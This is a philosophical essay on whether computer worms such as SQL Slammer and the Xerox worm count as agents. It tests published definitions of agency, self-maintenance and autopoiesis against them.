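# Computer worms and the definition of agency

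## Computer worms and the word "agent"

A computer worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Its hosts are the computers on which a copy runs or could run. Worms are mainly a computer security problem, but they also bear on the question, in philosophy and artificial intelligence, of what makes something an agent rather than a mere object or process. On the persistence definition of agency, a system is an agent if and only if it keeps itself or copies of itself going by acting on its surroundings. Even the simplest worm would qualify, because it acts on its surroundings to copy itself. Few people would call such a worm an agent, so either the definition is too broad or the common view of worms is wrong.

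### SQL Slammer

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, shows how simple a worm can be. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, among computers that had not installed Microsoft's fix for a flaw in its database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) analysed the program and reconstructed its spread from the traffic that reached monitored parts of the Internet.

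Each copy started by reading the number of milliseconds since its host computer had booted. It applied a fixed arithmetic rule to that number to produce a network address, and sent a duplicate of itself there. It then applied the rule to the result to produce the next address, and repeated the process for as long as it ran. Such addresses are pseudo-random, meaning that they look scattered although the starting values determine all of them in advance. If a duplicate reached a vulnerable machine, it began running there and did the same. The sender did not wait for a reply or record what happened, and it continued in the same way if the duplicate reached an immune machine, an infected one or none at all.

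Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. In an earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts. The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, and the team puts the total at 75,000 or more. The true number was certainly higher, because some copies never sent anything to a monitored address.

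Slammer spread this fast because it interacted less with its surroundings than Code Red, a worm of July 2001. Code Red infected more hosts (over 359,000), but its population took about 37 minutes to double. It had to open a connection to each address, and the part of the program doing so had to wait for an answer or a time-out before trying the next. Slammer never waited, so the main limit on it was network capacity, and in the early phase the average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second.

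The lack of feedback also had drawbacks. Slammer's author made arithmetic mistakes in the address rule, so each copy cycled through a list of addresses much shorter than the full range of the Internet. A single copy could never reach many machines, and it had no way to detect this. The worm still covered the Internet because different copies started from different numbers and went through different lists. After about three minutes, the copies were competing for network capacity, and growth slowed. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped sending packets once it had infected the whole susceptible population. Slammer kept sending them to machines that were already infected.

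### Worms, viruses and programs that print themselves

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, distinguishes worms from viruses, which also copy themselves, by whether the program can run on its own. A virus is code that inserts itself into other programs and runs when they run, while a worm runs independently and leaves other programs unaltered. Spafford uses "host" for the program a virus has entered, but a worm's host is a computer. A program doesn't have to cause damage to be a worm. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who described the first worms in 1982, used theirs to reclaim file space, shut off idle workstations and deliver mail.

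A program can also copy itself without moving to another machine. A quine, for example, is a program whose only output is its own text. That text stays on a screen or in a file until a person or another program runs it, whereas a copy of Slammer starts running without help when it reaches a vulnerable machine. Fred Cohen's formal definition of "computer virus", from 1983, covers every program that can reproduce itself, regardless of these differences. By Spafford's account, it also includes compilers, text editors and ordinary file-transfer software. Copying alone is too common among programs to distinguish even worms from other software.

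Spafford also doubts that the code does the copying at all. He compares a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine from the blueprints and use it to copy them, but the blueprints would not have reproduced themselves. Likewise, the computer that carries out a virus's instructions makes the copy. The comparison fits the printed text of a quine, or a listing of Slammer's code, better than it fits a worm in operation. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, insists that a running program is a physical thing that occupies memory and uses energy. If "the worm" means the running copy, including both the instructions and whatever part of the host is executing them, then it is a physical process with effects of its own, and one can sensibly ask whether it is an agent. One can ask the same about the whole population of copies, and the answer may be different because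 the population reached addresses that no single copy could.

### Environment, sensing, action and policy

A system's environment is everything outside it that it can interact with. The system senses its environment when the environment's state affects the system's internal state and, through that, what it does. It acts when its output changes the environment. Its policy is the rule, built in or learned, that determines what it does in each situation it can detect.

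Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook on artificial intelligence, build a very broad definition from these parts. An agent, for them, is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. What the agent perceives at a given moment is a percept, and the policy (they call it a mapping) assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, writes this as

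f : P* → A

where P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of them, and A the set of actions. The example in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. An observer could write this policy out as a table, with a row for each history of percepts, without ever opening the machine.

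Slammer has a very simple policy. Its environment is the host and the network, and its only actions are sending packets, which the later edition lists among the actions of software agents. The same passage lists incoming packets among the things software agents perceive, but a running copy of Slammer takes in none. It gets its starting values from the host and takes no input after that. If s stands for those values, the copy sends its nth packet to the address g(s, n), where g is a fixed function, so later events don't affect the address. Russell and Norvig call an ordinary clock a "degenerate agent" because its percept sequence is empty, so its hands move the same way whatever happens outside. Slammer is similar, except that it takes one reading when it starts.

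One can certainly view Slammer as an agent in this sense, which is enough to meet the definition. But Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In the later edition, they concede that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Their definition therefore provides a vocabulary for describing worms but doesn't settle the dispute about them.

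Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs. They object that if all input counts as sensing and all output as acting, every program is an agent. Under their definition, an autonomous agent must be part of an environment, and must sense it and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses in the future. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accept such results as a risk of proposing any definition.

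They also list computer viruses as a class of software agent, but the worm Slammer is harder to classify. A single copy senses nothing after it starts, so its actions cannot affect what it senses later, and it strictly fails the definition. The population comes slightly closer to meeting it, because every successful packet starts a new copy, which reads the timer of its new host. Those readings spread the search across different addresses, but they carry no information about where the vulnerable machines are.

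### Two uses of "agency"

Philosophers and biologists often mean different things by "agency". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the word usually refers to the performance of intentional actions, which philosophers connect closely with acting for reasons. On the standard theory, which builds on Donald Davidson's work, something is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar by doing so. Alerting the burglar counts as an action only because of its connection with turning on the light.

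Slammer led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service. It would be far-fetched to attribute these effects to desires or beliefs in 376 bytes of code. If anyone acted intentionally, it was the worm's author, about whose identity and motive Moore and colleagues found very few clues.

The other use of the word is more modest. In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a neutrophil, an immune cell, through a microscope as it crawled after a zigzagging bacterium and engulfed it. Hardly anyone would say that the cell had reasons, yet its behaviour looks different from that of a speck drifting in the same fluid. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), which describes this film in a report on biological agency, defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. It adds that biology has no widely accepted theory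 of what agency is or how it arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar notion called "minimal agency", which it takes from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). Minimal agency does not require mental representations, which are inner states that stand for something, as beliefs do. People who ascribe agency to bacteria or simple robots generally mean something like this.

The argument about computer worms concerns minimal agency. Someone who holds that all agency is intentional can easily exclude worms, but will probably have to exclude bacteria as well. Anyone who wants to count bacteria as agents but not worms has to say what bacteria have that worms lack. The very broad sense of agency, in which anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, does not separate the two, because agency in that sense is virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks.

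Ordinary ways of talking are a poor guide too. People tend to attribute desires and beliefs even to animated objects when interpreting their movements. Moore and colleagues title one section of their article "How Slammer chooses its victims", although that section describes random scanning.

### Cases for comparison

Five other systems are useful for testing a definition of minimal agency because each resembles Slammer in some ways and differs from it in others.

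- A flame keeps itself going by heating the fuel that it then burns, and it spreads to whatever fuel lies close enough. It contains no instructions and nothing that one could call a sensor.
- A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. It makes no copies and does nothing to maintain itself.
- A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient holds its course for longer while the concentration is rising, and so drifts towards the source. It also feeds, repairs itself and divides, and it is the case that most friends of minimal agency want to include.
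- A biological virus can multiply only inside a cell. Ackley, drawing on Richard Dawkins, describes such "parasitic replicators" as dependent on surroundings that will both copy their instructions and carry them out, and he notes that the interiors of cells and of computers are alike in offering this.
- A chess program that never copies itself answers each move of its opponent with a move of its own. Russell and Norvig put the size of a complete table for a chess-playing policy at about 35 to the power of 100 entries, so it has far more ways of responding to events than a worm like Slammer. It does nothing to keep itself running, and when someone closes it, it stops.

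## The argument that a spreading program would count as an agent

The persistence definition makes two claims. Its "if" half is that anything that keeps itself or copies of itself going by acting on its surroundings is an agent. Its "only if" half is that nothing else is one. Slammer looks like a counterexample to the "if" half, and one can set out the case as a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving an unacceptable consequence from it:

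1. Anything that keeps itself or copies of itself going by acting on its surroundings is an agent.
2. Slammer keeps copies of itself going by acting on its surroundings.
3. Slammer is not an agent.

Let P(x) mean that x keeps itself or its copies going by acting on its surroundings, let A(x) mean that x is an agent, and let s stand for Slammer. Premise 1 is then ∀x (P(x) → A(x)), and premise 2 is P(s). Together they imply A(s), which contradicts premise 3, ¬A(s). Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 must reject premise 1, and the persistence definition with it. But it is equally consistent to keep premises 1 and 2, reject premise 3, and conclude that Slammer is an agent.

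The three-step argument is a reconstruction from points that writers on agency make separately. It would also apply to a flame, which keeps itself going and spreads. But a flame contains no instructions, so a defender of the definition could exclude it with a small amendment, such as requiring that the system have a policy or make exact copies. Slammer is harder to exclude because it meets both requirements.

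### Agents that keep nothing going

The "only if" half also has counterexamples. In a message that Stephen (2023) quotes on a mailing list, Russ Abbott counts most living things as agents and says the most obvious software agents are programs that play games like chess. A chess program doesn't keep itself or any copy going, so the persistence definition excludes it.

Sterile animals are a less serious problem. A definition that mentioned only copies would exclude a mule, which has no offspring, but the words "itself or" include it because a mule finds food and avoids danger. A childless person on hunger strike is harder to include, since refusing food is plainly something the person does and it works against their survival. A defender of the definition could answer that the striker had stayed alive by eating for years beforehand, but could not say anything similar about the chess program.

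Some theorists would deny that the chess program is an agent. Matteo Mossio, a philosopher of biology, defines agency as the capacity of autonomous living beings to control their interactions with the environment, and to adapt their own organization and behaviour, so as to maintain their own existence. The objection to the "only if" half therefore depends on a judgement about chess programs that not everyone shares, just as the reductio depends on a judgement about Slammer.

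If the judgement about chess programs is right, however, adding conditions to the definition cannot fully repair it, because new conditions can only shrink the class of agents. A further condition might exclude Slammer, but including the chess program would mean dropping the persistence requirement.

### Published definitions that come close

Hardly anyone defends the bare persistence definition, but several published definitions are close to it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose in *Defining Agency* that an agent is an autonomous system that adaptively regulates how it interacts with its surroundings, and so helps keep itself going. Removing the requirements of autonomy and adaptive regulation leaves roughly the part of the persistence definition about a system keeping itself going.

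Definitions from computer science also come close to covering a spreading program. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994) defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose" in *KidSim*, a paper on an Apple system that let children build simulations without learning a programming language. The word "persistent" separates agents from subroutines, which are parts of a program that run when another part calls them. The phrase "dedicated to a specific purpose" separates agents from large applications with many functions. In their survey of such definitions, Franklin and Graesser single out the explicit requirement of persistence as new and important.

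Slammer fits this definition well. Once a copy is running, it doesn't wait for another program to call it, and it does only one thing. Smith and colleagues also say that agents have their own ideas about how to accomplish tasks, and their own agendas. These phrases mean something modest in KidSim, though nobody would use them to describe Slammer. A monkey's "ideas", for example, are a few rules, each with a "before" picture and an "after" picture. A child makes a rule for jumping over rocks by dragging the monkey over one while the system records the movement. Whenever part of the game board matches the "before" picture, the system carries out the recorded movement. The child can also add a test, such as requiring that the rock be no more than twice the monkey's height.

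The monkey responds to rocks, whereas Slammer responds to nothing after it starts, but the KidSim definition doesn't require an agent to respond to anything. It doesn't require agents to keep themselves running either, and the monkey persists only because KidSim keeps running it. Smith and colleagues say that their definition is by no means universally accepted.

*Towards a hierarchical taxonomy of autonomous agents* (Tosic and Agha, 2004) distinguishes weak from strong autonomous agency. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) reports that a weak autonomous agent must control its own state, react to events and persist, and that a strong one must also have goals and take the initiative.

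A running copy of Slammer arguably controls its own state, because it computes each new number from the last one without outside help. It also persists, in that it keeps running. But it isn't reactive, so it narrowly falls outside the definition. Code Red, an earlier worm, waited for replies, so events on the network did affect what it did next. If that counts as reactivity, Code Red has weak autonomous agency. Anyone who finds that conclusion as hard to accept as the one about Slammer can use the same reductio against the newer definition.

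Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin also offer their own classification of agents. Alongside reactive agents and agents that anticipate events, they list "inactive agents", which do the same thing whatever happens around them. Slammer fits this description, although "inactive" is a misleading name for a worm that sent thousands of packets a second.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

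Franklin and Graesser wanted to define the broadest class of agents and let others add conditions for narrower classes. Applying each clause of their definition to a payroll program and to Slammer shows which clauses exclude anything.

First, an agent must be part of an environment. This makes agency depend on circumstances, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. Franklin and Graesser contrast this with Russell and Norvig's definition, which they read as requiring only some environment in which one can view the system as sensing and acting. Slammer meets the condition on a networked computer, but on an isolated one its packets would reach nothing.

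An agent must also sense its environment and act on it. Franklin and Graesser allow that one could describe a payroll program's input as sensing and its output as acting. In the discussion before their definition, though, they say that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. A payroll program normally needs a clerk to enter its input and a paymaster to use its output. Slammer needs nobody for either task, although its only input is a reading of the host's timer.

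An agent must do these things over time, which a program that runs once on command does not. While discussing a rival definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser ask about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Such a program would come closer to running continuously, but it still wouldn't be an agent by their definition, because this month's payslips don't normally change the hours used to calculate next month's.

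The definition requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but the agent need not have chosen that agenda. It can consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that another agent designed in, as in software. Slammer's author could therefore have given the worm an agenda just by writing it, and whoever wrote the payroll program could have given that program one in the same way.

The remaining clause, about feedback, requires an agent to act so as to affect what it senses in the future. Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but that one that corrects errors as the writer types might well be. The corrections could be identical, but the second program keeps running and reading text that it has altered. This clause excludes a single copy of Slammer and the payroll program that calls itself.

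Despite this, Franklin and Graesser list computer viruses as agents. Their classification imitates biological taxonomy, with biological, robotic and computational agents as its kingdoms. They divide computational agents into software agents and artificial life agents, and software agents into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses. Their example of a task-specific agent is Sumpy, a program that moves through a file system, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the system is busy.

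Franklin and Graesser give no argument for including viruses, but one is easy to supply for some of them. A virus that looks for programs it has not yet entered meets the feedback clause in the same way as Sumpy, because each program it enters changes what its next search will find. The classification therefore doesn't commit Franklin and Graesser to calling every self-copying program an agent, and by their definition a copy of Slammer is not one.

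A worm's population of copies can be compared to a group of scheduling programs that come together to arrange a meeting for their users. Franklin and Graesser deny that such a group is an agent, because it disperses when the job is done. They say one could treat all the scheduling programs at a site as a single lasting agent, but only by considerably stretching the notions of sensing, acting and having an agenda. Slammer's copies did not disperse when they ran out of machines to infect, so the population meets the persistence requirement. Calling it an agent would still require stretching the other three notions in the same way.

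The definition is also less tidy than it looks. Franklin and Graesser say that all their agents are "reactive", which means that they respond in good time to changes in the environment, and "goal-oriented", which means that they do not simply act in response to it. A thermostat is reactive, but it is hard to see what it does beyond responding to the temperature. A copy of Slammer meets the second condition because it doesn't act in response to its environment, but for the same reason it isn't reactive. If a thermostat still counts as an agent, it must be because of its feedback loop.

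### Whether Slammer keeps itself going

Premise 2 could be false if the persistence belongs to something other than the worm. A single copy does nothing to keep itself running. The packets it sends don't make it run any longer, and it ends if someone shuts down the host. It meets the definition of persistence only because the definition includes the words "or copies of itself". The population does keep itself going, because when a few copies are lost, the rest continue to produce more. Deleting the words about copies from the definition would exclude the single copy, but the population would still qualify.

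A more serious objection is that the host computers, rather than the worm, may be doing the work. Spafford's comparison with blueprints applies to code in a file and is weaker against a running copy, but even a running copy depends on its host for electricity, a processor and a network connection. The worm contributes instructions, and one might say the computers do everything else.

Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a view of action that would support this doubt. On that view, a system is the source of what it does if it gathers and channels the energy for it. A cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane, but only undergoes something when it bursts under osmotic pressure. Slammer gathers no energy. But they find it unclear how the view applies to a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird controls its flight with very small movements, yet gliding towards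 a target seems to be an action. Relying on outside energy therefore doesn't show that a system is passive.

The bird adds control, and Slammer adds at least some. Its instructions determine what the host sends and to which address, and without them the host would send none of those packets. By contrast, the copy box in KidSim duplicates any object a child drags out of it. If the object is a monkey, the monkey's rules play no part in the copying, and the box would copy a rock in the same way. If Slammer had spread like that, with every computer automatically copying whatever it held, premise 2 would be false. But Slammer's own instructions brought about the copying, so the premise is true in the sense that matters for the definition. How much Slammer's dependence on hosts should count against it is a question about self-maintenance.

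The remaining term to examine is "acting". Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether the tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease count as agency. A tremor originates inside the patient and can knock over a cup, yet most people would hesitate to call it something the patient does. If acting requires something the tremor lacks, Slammer may lack it too, in which case premise 2 fails.

This defence saves premise 1 but may make the persistence definition circular. Barandiaran and colleagues warn against presupposing an account of action in order to define agency, because understanding one is part of understanding the other. In the plain sense, a system acts when its output changes its environment, and Slammer does that. In a richer sense, acting may just be what agents do. Nobody could then apply the persistence definition to Slammer without first deciding whether Slammer is an agent, which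 is what the definition was supposed to settle.

Someone might instead give "keeps going" a richer meaning. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's notion of persistence, which is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance. This notion is part of Nagel's account of goal-directed behaviour and has little to do with survival. A homing missile that corrects its course after a gust of wind is persistent in Nagel's sense until it destroys itself. A copy of Slammer can run for days without correcting anything. The two kinds of persistence are independent, so replacing one with the other would produce a new definition.

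### Grounds for denying that Slammer is an agent

If premise 2 holds, the reductio depends on the verdict that Slammer is not an agent. Franklin and Graesser accept a thermostat as an agent, which seems to undermine that verdict because it is then unclear why a worm should be excluded.

A thermostat's heating changes the temperature it reads next, whereas a copy of Slammer never reads anything again. Someone can therefore accept the thermostat as an agent because it has a feedback loop and reject Slammer because it lacks one. But the thermostat example still weakens any appeal to intuition alone. Calling a thermostat an agent sounds about as odd as calling Slammer one, and Franklin and Graesser kept their definition even though it includes thermostats. They think that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and that any exact definition of a real-world concept must fail in borderline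 cases.

That tolerance is reasonable for a definition that gets the central cases right, but the persistence definition admits flames along with worms and, on Abbott's view, excludes one of the most obvious examples of a software agent. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a scientific definition has to be precise and capture how people use the word in science and everyday life, and they treat their own proposal as open to revision. By that standard, the common verdict on Slammer is evidence against the persistence definition, though a good enough theory could justify rejecting that verdict. It would also help to have reasons for the verdict.

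One possible reason to deny that worms are agents is that they don't want anything. An article on The Society Pages, a sociology website, makes this point about WannaCry, ransomware that spread through a network vulnerability which the US National Security Agency had identified and exploited. Drawing on the work of Ernst Schraube, the article distinguishes being efficacious from being agentic. WannaCry could acquire money and information, but it wanted neither, and the agendas behind it were those of the American government and a criminal hacker. Slammer surely didn't want anything either. But if wanting involves a mental state, this shows only that Slammer lacks intentional agency, and leaves open whether it has minimal agency.

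Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that even a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Under their guidelines, an agent responds to stimuli by changing state, can change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Slammer meets only the second guideline while it runs.

They also hold that agenthood depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. This complicates premise 3, that Slammer is not an agent, because the premise specifies no level. An observer who could see only the packets' destinations, and not the arithmetic behind them, would find it harder to tell whether the rule was changing. But this does not support the persistence definition. Slammer's copying is visible at nearly any level one would use to describe a worm, so the definition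 would count Slammer as an agent even at levels where the observer can see that its rule never changes.

Another possible reason to deny that Slammer is an agent is that it isn't alive. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) treats agency as a major distinction between the living and the inert. On this account, organisms can generate both action and their own rules. Slammer's rule, including its arithmetic mistakes, came entirely from its author. This reason is more informative than an appeal to intuition because it is based on a specific ability that a bacterium might have and a worm might lack. But the distinction between living and inert things would, on its own, exclude every machine regardless of its behaviour. A person who finds the chess program a clear case of agency will not accept that distinction as the boundary.

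A better reason is that calling Slammer an agent explains nothing about it. Anyone who knows a copy's starting values and its address rule can work out every address it will send a packet to. Saying that the copy is trying to infect vulnerable machines adds nothing to that calculation. It also suggests several false predictions, such as that the copy will skip machines that are already infected or stop when no vulnerable ones remain.

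One can object that a chess program's code also fixes its moves, at least if it uses no random numbers, so talk of agency is in principle just as redundant there. But few people could work out the program's next move from its code, while many could guess that it will take an undefended queen, so describing it as trying to win is a useful shortcut. The mechanical description of Slammer is already short, and a description in terms of aims is wrong in important ways. This supports premise 3 without assuming anything about minds or life, but it does assume that agency has to do with how well a certain kind of explanation works.

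### Accepting worms as agents

Some people will still keep premise 1 and accept the consequence. According to Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, the philosopher Samir Okasha describes a minimal concept of agency that would support them, on which an agent is anything that does something or behaves. Slammer fits that concept, but so do a flame and the boulder in Abbott's message, which crashes down a hill and which he says one could reasonably call an agent of destruction.

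If a spreading program counts as an agent, calling something an agent conveys very little. Willison (2024) quotes a warning from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, if nobody discusses what it means. Wooldridge adds that the lack of an agreed definition need not matter while people are building useful applications. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful until someone divides it into smaller classes.

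Accepting worms as agents also doesn't solve the original puzzle. A bacterium follows a gradient, repairs itself and changes its behavior when conditions change, and Slammer does none of this. If everyone agreed to call Slammer an agent, people would need another word for the difference and would have to argue about that word instead. The reductio is partly a dispute about how to use "agent", but these differences exist however people settle it.

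A more cautious reply is that Slammer is an agent to a very low degree. This reply abandons the persistence definition, though it can seem to keep it. Under that definition, a thing either is an agent or isn't, and Slammer and a bacterium are classified the same way. Anyone who thinks that Slammer has a trace of agency and a bacterium has much more needs a definition that allows for degrees.

Persistence and spread also can't easily supply the scale. If a system had more agency the faster it multiplied, Slammer would far outrank any bacterium, because its population doubled in seconds and even fast-growing bacteria take minutes. If agency increased with how long a system lasted, an old star would outrank every animal. People who rank Slammer near the bottom must be using some other criterion, such as how much it senses or how flexibly it behaves. Agency may well come in degrees, as graded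 accounts hold, but their ranking relies on features that the persistence definition leaves out.

Someone could reject the definition because of flames alone and remain undecided about how much agency worms such as Slammer have. Rejecting it also leaves open that persistence matters to agency. Mossio's view that agents maintain their own existence is compatible with the reductio, as long as self-maintenance requires more than what Slammer does.

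## Self-copying and self-maintenance

The phrase "keeps itself or copies of itself going" covers three different things. A single copy may survive, as a copy of Slammer does until someone shuts down its host. A lineage may continue because new copies replace lost ones, even if no single copy lasts. And a system may produce and repair its own parts. A bacterium does all three. A mule survives and heals but leaves no lineage. Slammer's copies survived and its lineage continued, but no copy repaired anything, so damage to a copy's code in memory would have remained.

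Survival is the least demanding of the three. Webster and Malcolm (2007), in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, mention a pen on a desk, which in a loose sense reproduces itself from one instant to the next. The pen meets their formal definition of reproduction, which requires only that an entity, or a copy or possible offspring of it, be present in one state of affairs and again after some sequence of actions.

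Theorists who make persistence part of agency, such as Mossio, usually mean self-maintenance, which requires an agent to produce and repair the parts and conditions it depends on. This requirement may well exclude Slammer, but we first need to establish how much of its own copying Slammer does.

### What a worm leaves to its host

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith classifies reproducers by whose machinery they use. According to *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, an online essay that takes up his scheme, a simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce by itself. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, can too, but its parts are themselves reproducers. Scaffolded reproducers, such as genes and biological viruses, depend on machinery outside themselves to reproduce. A computer worm is clearly scaffolded, since the host's processor runs the instructions that copy it.

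But a gene and a worm contribute very different amounts to their own copying. Webster and Malcolm offer a finer classification. They separate a reproducer's self-description, which specifies what to build, from the mechanism that builds a copy from it. They then ask which entity affords, or makes possible, each part of the process. Let Aff(r, r) be the set of actions that a reproducer r affords itself, meaning those it can perform whenever it is present. Let sd be the actions that obtain the self-description, and rm the actions that make a copy from it. There are four types:

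| Type | sd in Aff(r, r)? | rm in Aff(r, r)? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a mathematical model that reads a tape and builds a copy of itself |
| II | Yes | No | T4, a virus that injects its genes into a bacterium |
| III | No | Yes | A compiler that receives its own source code as input |
| IV | No | No | A photocopied page |

Webster and Malcolm don't classify any actual worm, but Slammer resembles T4. Slammer's 376 bytes are both the instructions for copying and what gets copied, so it brings its own description. It also performs the first stage of the copying by selecting an address and starting the transmission. The host's system software and network hardware then send the packet, and software on the receiving machine receives and starts it. T4 likewise injects its genes without help and leaves every later stage to the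 bacterium. By this reasoning, both are Type II.

However, the result depends on what one treats as background. Webster and Malcolm classify a simple computer virus twice. In their first model, the operating system is part of the laws of nature, and the only entities are the virus and the store of files. The virus is Type III because it needs the file store to find its own text. In their second model, the operating system is a separate entity that helps the virus, which makes the virus Type IV, like the photocopy. They attribute this odd result to the choice of model and suggest that people may want to draw the line between trivial and non-trivial reproduction differently for different purposes.

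The Slammer worm's type also depends on whether computers and networks count as part of the laws of nature. If they do, Slammer is as self-reliant as a bacterium. But if the processor counts as a separate entity, Slammer can't even read its own instructions without it.

Bacteria also need things from outside, but a reason to treat them differently from worms is that they use the raw material and energy they take in to build the machinery that reads their genes, whereas the machinery that runs a worm's code comes ready-made from outside.

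Webster and Malcolm conjecture that every reproducer outside Type I must at some point join with something else to form a Type I complex. T4 and the bacterium it has entered are one example, and a worm and its host would be another. But the worm and host together don't copy themselves, because they produce only another worm, and the next computer must already exist.

Even a Type I reproducer need not maintain itself. A machine could build perfect copies of itself without ever repairing its own broken parts.

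### The Xerox worm

The worm that John Shoch and Jon Hupp described in 1982 replaced its own parts. *In Search of "Autonomy"* (Witten, 1985) also describes it. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use idle time on a network of personal computers at Xerox without disturbing anyone's normal work. People had to be able to unplug or reassign any machine at any moment, so the worm could lose one without warning.

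Shoch and Hupp's worm consisted of several segments, each running on a different machine. The segments regularly sent one another an "I am alive" message, and none was in overall control. Shoch and Hupp set a target number of segments in advance. If the target was five and someone restarted one of the five machines, the other four segments would stop receiving messages from it. They would then look for an idle machine and load a new segment into it, coordinating the search so that they added only one.

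This maintenance code was separate from the worm's task. One version just announced its presence on each machine, and another displayed a picture on every screen. A third was an alarm clock that didn't depend on any particular computer, and a fourth carried out long graphics calculations.

Slammer's population also survived the loss of individual copies, but only because the remaining copies kept sending packets as before. The population had no target size, and no copy could detect whether another had stopped. The Xerox worm, by contrast, responded to the loss of a copy by starting a replacement.

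Shoch and Hupp once left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of machines apparently crashed the next morning. When they restarted one, the worm soon loaded a segment into it and the segment crashed. Because the worm was still below its target size, it kept looking for machines. Its maintenance code could detect a missing segment but could not fix whatever was making the replacements crash.

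### Autopoiesis and the two senses of autonomy

Witten uses the Xerox worm to examine what it could mean for a machine to be autonomous. He finds two meanings in the dictionary. One is self-government, which for a machine would mean setting its own goals and choosing how to pursue them. The other, from biology, is organic independence, an organism's ability to preserve its own organization in changeable surroundings.

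The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea of self-maintenance under the name autopoiesis, which means "self-production". An autopoietic system develops and maintains its own organization, and that same organization carries out the maintenance. Witten's example is a living cell, which contains about 100,000 large molecules and replaces all of them about 10,000 times in its life, yet remains the same cell. Its molecules carry out the processes that make more such molecules. Some versions of the definition also require these processes to produce a boundary, such as a cell's membrane.

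Autopoiesis is narrower than homeostasis, which is the tendency to keep some internal condition, such as body temperature, stable when the surroundings change. An autopoietic system keeps its own organization constant. A thermostat is not autopoietic because it stabilizes the temperature of a room but produces none of its own parts.

Witten concludes that the Xerox worm is autopoietic, although it isn't alive and makes no material of its own. He considers ordinary computer viruses "not really autopoietic" because their copies generally don't remain in contact, though he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't. His reasoning also excludes Slammer, because its 75,000 copies were separate programs rather than parts of one system that maintained itself, as the segments of a Xerox worm were.

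The verdict on the Xerox worm is open to dispute. Witten reports that Varela and others restrict autopoiesis to chemical processes in which a system renews its own material. Witten concedes that without this restriction, it is unclear how the system would produce a boundary, and therefore what autopoiesis has to do with identity or autonomy. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the worm. The worm produced all of its segments after the first, but if its parts also include the processors and memory in which the segments ran, it produced almost nothing that it depended on.

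Witten allows that programs that copy themselves have survival as a goal "in some sense", and that a damaged worm shows this by repairing itself. But he considers this weaker goal-seeking than that of organisms, which sense danger and act to prevent their own destruction. The Xerox worm did nothing to protect its segments and responded only after one was lost.

The worm's maintenance was also largely separate from its work. The same maintenance code could support an alarm clock or a picture display, and ringing the alarm did nothing to keep the worm running. By contrast, a bacterium helps keep itself alive by swimming towards sugar. A definition of agency that required only self-repair would leave out this connection between behaviour and self-maintenance.

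### Kauffman's work cycle

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, tries to make the connection through energy. On Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other thinkers, he proposes that to act on its own behalf, a physical system must be able to replicate and perform a thermodynamic work cycle. He adds that he isn't sure he is right.

In a work cycle, a system takes in energy, uses some of it to do work, and returns to its starting state. A steam engine does this repeatedly but doesn't replicate. A bacterium performs work cycles and also replicates, using energy from its food to drive reactions that wouldn't otherwise take place, including those that build a second bacterium.

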